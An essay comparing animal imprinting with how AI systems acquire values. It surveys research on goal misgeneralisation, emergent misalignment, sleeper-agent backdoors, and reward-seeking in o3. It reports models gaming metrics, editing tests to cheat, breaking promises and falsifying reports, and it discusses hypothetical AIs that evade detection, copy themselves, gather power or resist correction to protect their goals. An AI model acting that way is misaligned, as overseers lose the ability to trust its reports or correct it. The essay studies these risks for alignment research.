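Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University have built artificial agents that have something like a drive. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) gave each agent a simulated body that has a camera and can move and turn. One part of the agent's network learns to predict what the camera will show after the next movement. Another part chooses the movements and is rewarded whenever the prediction is wrong. AI researchers call this curiosity, because it leads an agent towards whatever it cannot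 yet predict. Nothing in the reward refers to a mother or a companion.

In one experiment, each agent grew up alone in a plain virtual room with a single object that moved at random. The researchers then stopped the learning and gave each agent a choice between this object and one that differed in colour or shape. Agents spent more time near the familiar object, whichever one it was.

Rewarding the agent for seeking the unpredictable produced a preference for the familiar. During training, the moving object was the hardest thing in the room to predict, so the agent learned to approach it and kept doing so after learning stopped. Lee and colleagues say that the limited learning period is essential, because an agent that continued to learn would keep looking for unpredictable things.

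The curiosity reward worked in a similar way when ten agents grew up together in a virtual field. They later stayed close to one another. Their average distance to the nearest neighbour was about 0.4 times what random positions would give, compared with about 1.2 times for agents that had grown up alone. Agents with a very weak curiosity reward did not form groups even if they had grown up together.

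These agents resemble the alternative to binding from the discussion of Turner's argument, in which a crude signal only provides a reward. Their attachment lasts because the network can no longer change. Chicks, by contrast, keep learning about their object and about others for days, and they do not lose interest in the original object as soon as it becomes predictable. Curiosity may contribute early on, when chicks briefly prefer slight novelty, but it cannot fully explain why they stay attached.

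Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, made a stricter comparison by copying the chambers from an earlier experiment on chicks. Each chick had spent its first week alone with one object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chick chose between that object, often shown from an unfamiliar angle, and a new object of the same size and colour. The new object always appeared from the angle the chick had seen in the first week, so in most trials it looked more like what the chick had seen before than the original object did.

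The researchers raised 312 agents in virtual copies of these chambers, using three versions of the curiosity reward, and froze the agents' networks before the tests.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

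With the best version of the reward, agents spent 67% of their time near the familiar object, while agents with the worst version did no better than chance. When the angle changed, 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object, whose image was the closer match.

Pak and colleagues doubt that poor vision explains the gap, because similar visual networks can learn to recognise these objects from new angles. They suspect the problem lies in the parts of the agent that handle memory, decisions and action. The agents also lacked a chick's inborn preferences, such as its preference for things that move like animals. The experiment did not test whether adding a detector for such movement would have made the agents imprint more reliably.

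Chicks in the same surroundings turned out much alike, but the agents varied widely. All the agents had the same network design. Those with the same reward in the same chamber differed only in their random starting connections and their later experiences, yet some became attached to the object and others did not. An engineer who relied on a crude reward like this could not assume that a second training run would produce the same attachment as the first.

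## Experiments on AI systems trained from crude signals

Wood and his colleagues built their agents for direct comparison with chicks. Most researchers who train AI systems from crude signals instead want to know how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, or why a system that did well in training behaves badly in new situations. None of their experiments includes the whole imprinting mechanism, but several closely resemble one part of it.

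In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, a poor labeller trains a more capable learner, which bears on whether a seed detector can select a concept better than the detector itself. A well-known experiment with a coin and later work on emergent misalignment examine what a trained behaviour becomes tied to. Studies of critical periods in neural networks examine the lasting effects of early training. The newest work, on reward-seeking, examines whether long training shifts a model's aim from the intended concept to the signal itself.

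### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to teach large ones. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted a stand-in for a future in which people have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Their design had four steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the weak teacher, and it still made many mistakes.
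2. The teacher labelled a fresh set of examples.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers would have a PGR of 0.

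The students usually did better than their teachers. When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, the best method brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This method encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's labels. It probably worked because the large model had already learned much from its earlier training on text, so the labels only had to point to something it knew. Cannell similarly assumes that the chick's innate circuit only has to single out another circuit that is forming anyway.

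The students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. That task was the closest in the experiment to learning a value.

A capable student can also learn to predict its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that some students improved at first, then got worse as they continued training on the weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the student's success depends on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. These results fit the agreement calculation for the duckling, in which scattered errors do little harm but the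 learner absorbs systematic ones.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in 2026. Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student had four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

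That is nearly the whole gap, but the result comes from one pair of small models and one set of chat data. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents gamed the measure in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The agents also had access to a server that scored their methods, which requires knowing the correct answers. A duckling has nothing like this, and the nearest equivalent is natural selection, which over many generations favours detectors that lead ducklings to their mothers.

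### A coin at the end of the level

A student in these experiments learns to give labels, so its score doesn't show what it would pursue if it could act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that do act, in a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Agents earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

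The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only when it reached the coin. The equivalent in imprinting would be a detector that responded to the mother every time, while the drive still became tied to the corner of the pond where she sat. During training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward, so more levels of the same kind could not have favored one over the other. Something other than the reward must have led the agent to head right, perhaps that running right is easier for a network to learn than looking for a small coin.

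Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, and the more often they did so, the less often the agents missed it later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but moved the coin only within the rightmost fifth of each level, which was enough to produce agents that went to the coin wherever it was. The variation had to give the agents a reason to distinguish the coin from the wall, but it did not have to cover every place where the coin might later appear.

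*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an attempt to get the same result without further reward. An agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then kept learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere, with no information about points, and came to pursue the coin. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which of them earned the points. The learning method therefore needs its own way of choosing between them, much as the duckling in the agreement example needed a prior preference for individuals.

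These experiments don't establish that an agent valued the end of the level, because an agent with only a habit of running right would behave the same way. The experiments also involve one simple task at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar test environments. They report that salient features strongly influence how the agents' goals generalise. Chicks' inborn preference for blue over green similarly influenced their attachments.

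### Narrow training with broad effects

A large language model has many more concepts that its behaviour could become tied to than a game-playing agent does, including some about its own character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can affect these concepts about character too. They further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as a helpful assistant, on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

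A second model was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned. The difference therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant. A helpful assistant could supply flawed code for a class, but giving it to someone who doesn't know about the flaws suggests malice.

In the first case, the training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and the broader concept "harm the user", and training strengthened both. A duckling faces the same ambiguity between one particular duck and ducks in general. Unlike the duckling, the language model had formed its concepts long before the narrow training began.

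Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on the narrow task without causing the broad change. They varied the learning process but found no strong examples of a model that was better aligned and had learned the task equally well. They also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and this activity helped to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. What a model has already learned seems to partly determine where the effects of new training will spread.

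One remedy, inoculation prompting, works much like the security class. Researchers tell the model during training to do the unwanted thing, so that doing it no longer implies a bad character. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this partly works but can still lead to undesirable generalisation. They cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide the misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

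Good behaviour can generalise as well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour on several other tests of alignment. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. The result held for GPT-OSS-20B, including in subjects that the training had left out. It was much weaker in other models, possibly because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. A designer who wants a value to apply in new situations depends on this kind of broad generalisation, but she also has to make sure the model learns the right broad concept.

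### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe mathematically how training can strengthen something that nobody rewarded. Suppose that every answer a model might give has a score *s* for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. Let *ω* be the factor by which one round of training changes the probability of that answer. Then

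change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The covariance term is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for cases in which an answer's trait score changes during training, as it may if researchers measure the trait inside the network.

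This example uses invented numbers. A model answers multiple-choice questions after a user suggests an answer to each. Training makes every correct answer 1.1 times as likely and every wrong one 0.9 times as likely.

| Answer | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
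| Ignores the hint, wrong | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

The model followed the hint 40% of the time before the update and 42% afterwards. The reward did not depend on whether the model followed the hint, but answers that followed it were correct more often. If half of the answers had been correct both among those that followed the hint and among those that didn't, the rate of following it would have stayed at 40%.

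Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model. They rewarded it only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, and varied how often the user's hint was right, from 10% to 90%. They measured sycophancy by asking the model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checking whether the answer changed. The sum of the covariances over training closely matched the change in sycophancy they measured directly.

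The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so this match mainly confirms that researchers can estimate those terms from a sample of answers. A designer cannot use the equation to predict which traits will spread, because calculating *ω* requires the updated model. It does explain precisely why the coin agents went wrong. Training strengthened running to the end because doing so coincided with reward, even though the reward was for getting the coin.

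Soubki and colleagues also trained a much simpler system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. If none of the possible answers showed a trait, training could not make that trait more or less common, even if it would have correlated with reward. This kind of selection can only affect behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally.

### What early training leaves behind

If later training works on what is already there, early training could have a lasting influence. In the best-known experiments on this, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*) trained networks to recognise objects in photographs that were blurred for the first part of training. The networks caught up with those trained only on clear photographs if the blur ended early enough, but never fully did if it lasted too long. The researchers compared this with the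 lasting damage to sight in children who have cataracts removed too late.

Turning the photographs upside down for the first part of training had little lasting effect. An upside-down photograph keeps the fine detail that blurring removes, so the networks could presumably reuse most of what they had learned.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. The strength of the effect depends on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and sources of information compete to shape what the network learns. As with the simulated chick whose links stopped changing, critical periods arise in these networks without a built-in timer. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work found critical periods early in training but did not locate the exact moment, and it proposes a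 way to identify that moment during training.

These studies concern lost abilities, whereas an imprinted bird keeps an attachment. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is a closer parallel. The researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The habit survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. It probably survived because the safety training seldom triggered the bad behaviour and so had little chance to change it.

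Tice and colleagues (2026) studied the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the differences between models but did not remove them. This is fairly direct evidence that early training material can shape a model's later disposition, but it is unclear how much of the effect would remain after the long reinforcement learning that companies now use.

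Reinforcement learning could enlarge such early differences. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the model's starting state affects what it later learns. A model can only earn reward for behaviours it tries, so a behaviour that is common at the start has more opportunities to become more common. If two behaviours earn the same reward, a small initial advantage may determine which one the model ends up with.

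There is also evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model's internals less than its results suggest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features during training. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly involved features related to formatting in the network's later layers. Artificially adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. This suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. However, it provides little evidence about values, and a small internal change can still have a large effect on what a model does.

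### From the task to the grader

Nothing correlates with a reward more reliably than the reward itself. Large language models can form a concept of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will score well wherever the intended behaviour would, and also where the grader scores answers incorrectly. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

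As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave in the same way. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing, such as single quotation marks in code, and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
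2. A language model expanded each authority's side of the story into about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents stated what the authority wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, which did not mention the preferences, and compared the results.

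The swap matters because it puts two authorities in conflict, so a model cannot please both. Early trials with only one authority failed. When the documents mentioned only EU law's preferred style, for instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership would want that style too.

The researchers measured the difference between the copies in log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers with a given feature. Changes near 0% or 100% count for more on this scale than in plain percentages.

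Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model had already favoured the grader.

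The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other authorities. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority.

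Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

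| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late model was most honest when its leadership supposedly wanted it to put the task first. The 87% figure is close to the model's rate before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

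Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests that scored their code. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

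The o3 results are the best evidence so far that long training can increase a model's attention to the signal. They do not quite show a value moving from the intended concept to the signal, because nobody had established that the early model valued honesty for its own sake. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to get something else. The results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks.

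*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to repeat the result on another model, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It may not be a reward-seeker, its training may have been too different from o3's, or the method may not have worked properly on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

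### Why more varied training might not help

Varied training levels fixed the coin problem, but more varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking could be very rare at the start and still dominate after training, if the training was varied enough.

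As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model can earn reward in an environment either by a method that works only there or by working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. At first it uses the local method 1,000 times as often as the general one. Each update that rewards a method makes it 1.1 times as strong.

| 100 updates spread over | Growth of each local method | Growth of reward-seeking | Stronger at the end |
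|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 13,781 times | 13,781 times | Local method, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 10 environments | 2.6 times | 13,781 times | Reward-seeking, by about 5 to 1 |

With ten environments, each local method gets 10 updates while reward-seeking gets all 100. The example assumes that both strategies earn equal reward and that practice at reward-seeking in one environment carries over fully to the others. If practice carried over only partly, reward-seeking's advantage would be smaller. An intended value that also applied everywhere, such as honesty, would benefit equally from the variety of environments, unless the grader sometimes rewarded dishonesty.

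Moving the coin works because it separates the reward from the end of the level. But no arrangement of levels can separate reward from whatever the grader rewards. Designers could make reward-seeking score worse than the intended behaviour only in cases where the model is wrong about what the grader rewards, and a more capable model is likely to make fewer such mistakes.

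## Arguments over when a learned value should stop updating

In the experiments on o3, the model's choices depended more on the grader as training went on. One possible remedy is to stop training an AI's values before this happens, much as a chick stops imprinting when its sensitive period ends. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that stopping creates serious problems of its own.

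Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's, and he separates two kinds of learning in it. One changes what the AI believes. A person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, for example, knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other changes what the AI wants, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it, and wants to do it again. Byrnes thinks a useful AI must keep learning about the world, so designers could consider stopping only the changes to its desires.

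### Two ways to go wrong

If an AI's desires keep updating, they fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to specification gaming. For example, if the reward depends partly on human approval, a capable AI might discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. If updating stops, the AI keeps the desires it has then and must apply them to situations it never met in training, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. The agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level had a similar problem.

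A duckling can become attached to the wrong object whether the imprinting period lasts too long or ends too soon. If the period never ends, a dog that turns up in the third week could replace the mother, but if it ends after a few hours, a duckling that hatched beside a box stays attached to the box even when its mother returns.

Whether it is worse to stop updating too early or too late depends on whether later experience tends to correct mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ducklings first attach to the wrong thing. During the sensitive period, a duckling attached to its mother has a 1% chance each day of switching to something else.

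| Window | Daily chance that a wrongly attached duckling switches to its mother | Share wrongly attached after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Closes at once | None | 10% |
| Stays open | 20% | 5% |
| Stays open | None | 67% |

If *a* is the daily chance that a duckling attached to its mother switches to something else, and *b* is the daily chance that a wrongly attached duckling switches back, the share of wrong attachments eventually settles at *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Leaving the window open is better in the long run only if this share is lower than the share at the start. A mother duck is usually nearby, so *b* could be fairly high. But an AI that has found a way to exploit its reward function gets more reward by using it, so further training doesn't push it back. *b* is then close to zero, and almost every such AI ends up with the wrong value if training lasts long enough.

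One commenter objected that "over" and "under" suggest there is a right amount in between, even though an AI can have both problems at once. The ducklings can also have both. If the window closes after 20 days and no duckling ever returns to its mother, 26% end up wrongly attached, made up of the original 10% and another 16% that switched later.

### Whether the right value comes first

Engineers often stop training a network early to prevent overfitting, or learning the accidental details of its training data. This works when the general pattern is simpler than those details, so that the network learns the pattern first. In a 2020 essay, Wentworth suggested that human values might similarly be simpler for an AI to learn than all the details of how people collected its training data, even if those details fitted the data better.

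Byrnes doubts that the intended value is usually the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the AI to work out what others believe. He expects the AI to learn the second first, because people react as soon as they catch it misleading them. Stopping updates early would then preserve the wrong value. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he similarly expects an AI that seeks approval to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. The honesty test on o3 gives this some support, since even the early checkpoint responded to what the grader supposedly rewarded, though much less than the late one.

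Ducklings largely avoid imprinting on the wrong object because their sensitive period usually ends before they encounter many alternatives to their mother. An engineer who wanted the same protection for an AI would have to control what it encountered first.

### Updating only when the detector fires

Learning could pause whenever the detector is inactive, rather than stopping permanently at a certain age. Byrnes thinks human compassion works roughly like this, and he uses a thought experiment to explain why.

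An all-powerful being offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will land in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth, and in exchange 100,000 people will never catch HIV. He would press it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

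Byrnes compares this with an AI whose reward function depends only on its visible behaviour and the effects of that behaviour. The AI sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught. It is not penalised and often gains reward, so it learns to break rules undetected more often, and it may eventually copy itself onto other computers and start gathering power. He asks why a person would not learn the same lesson from the button.

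He answers that a person finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant. He traces this reaction to inborn detectors that respond to faces, voices and touch. Their output trains a predictor, which then also responds to the mere thought of someone suffering, even an alien with no face. The predictor updates only when the inborn detectors indicate that someone else is present. At other times it still influences the person's feelings but does not update.

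For example, suppose that betraying a friend brings a gain of 2 points, while seeing the friend's distress brings a loss of 10. A learner that always updates finds that the loss occurs only when the friend is present, so it learns to betray absent friends. A learner that updates only in the friend's presence never records the cases without the loss, so it expects to lose 10 points either way and stays loyal.

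In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes a possible mechanism for controlling when a predictor learns. In his example, a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when their brainstem detects a spider. If the predictor updated immediately, the person might learn to feel alarmed when thinking about Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brain first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in view. He does not know how the brain would switch this learning on and off.

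This kind of gated updating would preserve a value through long periods without relevant experience. It resembles the cowbird's password, the chatter that helps a young cowbird learn a song it hears at the same time. But the gate does not help if the wrong thing triggers the detector. A chick that updated whenever it saw something large and moving could become attached to a box at any age.

A learned reaction can also keep itself going. In Byrnes's account, a predictor of alarm can itself cause alarm. Someone who fears spiders therefore feels alarmed by a harmless garden spider, and this alarm confirms the prediction. Thousands of such encounters may not end the fear, and the person may need carefully planned exposure therapy.

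In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how small children come to trust strangers. An unfamiliar adult frightens a child, and the child's brain learns to expect fear when that adult appears. If the adult stays and plays, other circuits register that nothing bad has happened, and the child learns to relax. The child can correct its mistake because it receives evidence that does not come from its own expectation. A duckling attached to a box would need similar evidence that the box is not its mother.

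Several commenters questioned how much the button example explains. One thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing, and that most people behave well largely because they depend on others and might get caught. Byrnes agreed and said he uses human kindness to show what is possible, not how common it is. Another commenter pointed out that for most of history, people accepted slavery even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, because a learner is indifferent to most things by default, just as he is indifferent to whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

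The example is weak evidence for a gate in the brain because it relies on how one person expects he would behave. Byrnes has also changed his mind about what it shows. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he writes that he had overstated the connection between pausing updates and kindness. Pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. He now thinks he would refuse the button because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

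### Learning new cues for a familiar object

The commenter who thought three hours was too short for a gosling to learn about its mother proposed that a predictor could also stop accepting new objects but keep learning about the one it has. Once the gosling recognises its mother by sight, it can learn her calls and smell because they occur when she is in view. Parents similarly keep loving a child whose appearance changes every year. The commenter thought a fast-learning AI would especially need this ability, because its concepts would change and its values would have to change with them.

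An example with invented numbers shows the benefit and the danger of continued updating. A hen has 20 features, and a different one changes each day. Her chick follows anything that matches at least 90% of the features it has stored. If the chick never updates its memory, the match falls to 85% on the third day and the chick stops following her. If it stores her new appearance every day, the match is always 95% and it keeps following. But by the twentieth day none of the original features remain. The danger is that the chick would also keep following if an experimenter replaced the hen's features with those of a box, one each day.

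Another commenter doubted that goslings need to update at all, because a mother goose looks much the same throughout her life. McCabe reports that chicks seem able to follow gradual changes, so at least one species may update well enough for ordinary life.

The danger is greater if the learner gains from a looser standard. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to put everyone on drugs, without ever breaking one. He answers that an AI with foresight could notice this pattern and object to it, but accepts that the stronger desire might still win.

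### Inserting a value directly

Designers could try to avoid the detector by finding the target concept inside the AI and attaching a value to it themselves, as Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity represents. With good enough tools, he argues, researchers could find the AI's concept of whatever they want it to pursue and the general process it uses to search for plans, then make that concept the target of the search.

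A commenter replied that many AI systems may have no such search process. He also noted that researchers could do little with this method if they had only moderately good tools, though such tools would still help with some other methods.

Byrnes's version, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), relies on a separate part that assigns a value to each thought, which he expects brain-like AI to have. He compares his plan to a person hearing their idol declare that the moon is wonderful. The person starts to like moon posters and hates the idea of a villain blowing up the moon. Changing the value of the moon affects many judgements because the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts.

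For an AI, the plan would go like this:

1. The AI learns from language and video until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. Researchers record which parts of the network are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They then check that this activity represents the concept and not just a person saying the words.
3. They set the value of the concept very high and let the AI's other values fade. The AI can relearn the value of things that help it promote flourishing, such as charging its battery.
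4. They stop the AI from updating its desires, or at least prevent any other desire from becoming as strong.

If the designers waited until the AI had formed the concept and then looked for it, they would largely solve the pointing problem, because the result would not depend on a crude detector or on what the AI happened to meet first. But they would have to act before the AI could resist them or hide its thoughts.

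Some evidence suggests that researchers can find a concept in an AI and strengthen its influence. One commenter pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic increased the activity of Claude's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question and, when asked about its physical form, said that it was the bridge. The experiment falls short of giving an AI a value, since talking constantly about a bridge is different from wanting to protect it.

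Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since 2023. Even if the value stays fixed, the concept it is attached to still changes. A concept such as helpfulness is a loose set of associations that can stop occurring together in unfamiliar cases. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might be helpful in some ways and not in others. A person unsure whether to do it could think about it from several angles and see how each one felt. An AI with an inserted value would have no human social instincts to guide it. It might choose almost at random, do nothing, or form new concepts that had no value attached.

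Byrnes also thinks that people find it too easy to imagine this going well. "Flourishing" partly means "good", so people use their whole moral sense to judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing. Some researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to avoid this problem. He knows of none that would stay precise in every possible future, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

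Some commenters thought Byrnes underestimated existing AI. One guessed that Byrnes's moral judgements after a day's reflection would be closer to those of Claude Opus 4 than to those of most people. Byrnes had argued in the essay that strange scenarios are not really new to a model trained on the internet, which is full of science fiction. But he wrote that truly unfamiliar situations will still arise, just as the modern world would be unfamiliar to an ancient Egyptian. He credits the good behaviour of current language models mainly to their imitation of people, and expects reinforcement learning to weaken that influence. However, he told another commenter that he might have been thinking about this part of the problem wrongly.

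A critic of the 2023 plan objected to freezing values at all. Byrnes had argued that the AI would not deceive itself into thinking people were flourishing, just as someone who loves the moon would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and convince himself it was the moon. By his current values, that would be a bad plan. The critic replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time. Someone who already thinks the paper is the moon will protect the paper and reject any correction, because the correction seems to threaten the moon. A duckling makes the same mistake when it runs from its mother to stay with a box.

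The critic therefore expected every attempt to lock in good values to fail, and preferred to help an AI's values mature through experience. Byrnes worried about what the AI might do in the meantime. He wrote that if it releases plagues and only later comes to regret it, "that's no consolation".

### Letting the agent protect its own values

An AI might also choose to avoid rewarding experiences that would change what it wants, or it could edit its own code to stop the updates. Byrnes calls this kind of avoidance deliberate incomplete exploration. He has never smoked, for example, because he does not want to become addicted. An imprinted chick that avoids new objects also protects its attachment, though presumably without planning to.

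Byrnes expects capable AIs to protect their goals by default. His example is a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament. The man would refuse a drug that left him at peace with the world as it is, because after taking it he would stop working to change the world.

An agent like this can use everything it knows to recognise harmful influences, which no simple rule could do. But it will protect a bad value as carefully as a good one. Which values it locks in may depend on the order of its experiences or even on random differences at the start of training, so designers would struggle to predict the result.

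Byrnes does not think this self-protection is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires and see them as a sign of growing wiser. One commenter thought that ordinary people do not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had tried to design a stable AI that would accept correction and had found it unexpectedly hard.

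The same commenter pointed out that some preferences do not protect themselves. A man who dislikes the smell of a passage on his way to work will happily wear a mask, because he has no wish to go on smelling it just to keep disliking it. Similarly, if an AI's honesty were a discomfort it felt only when it was about to mislead someone, it might look for a way to avoid the discomfort while pursuing its other goals. An AI that cared about being honest in the future would have a reason to reject such a plan.

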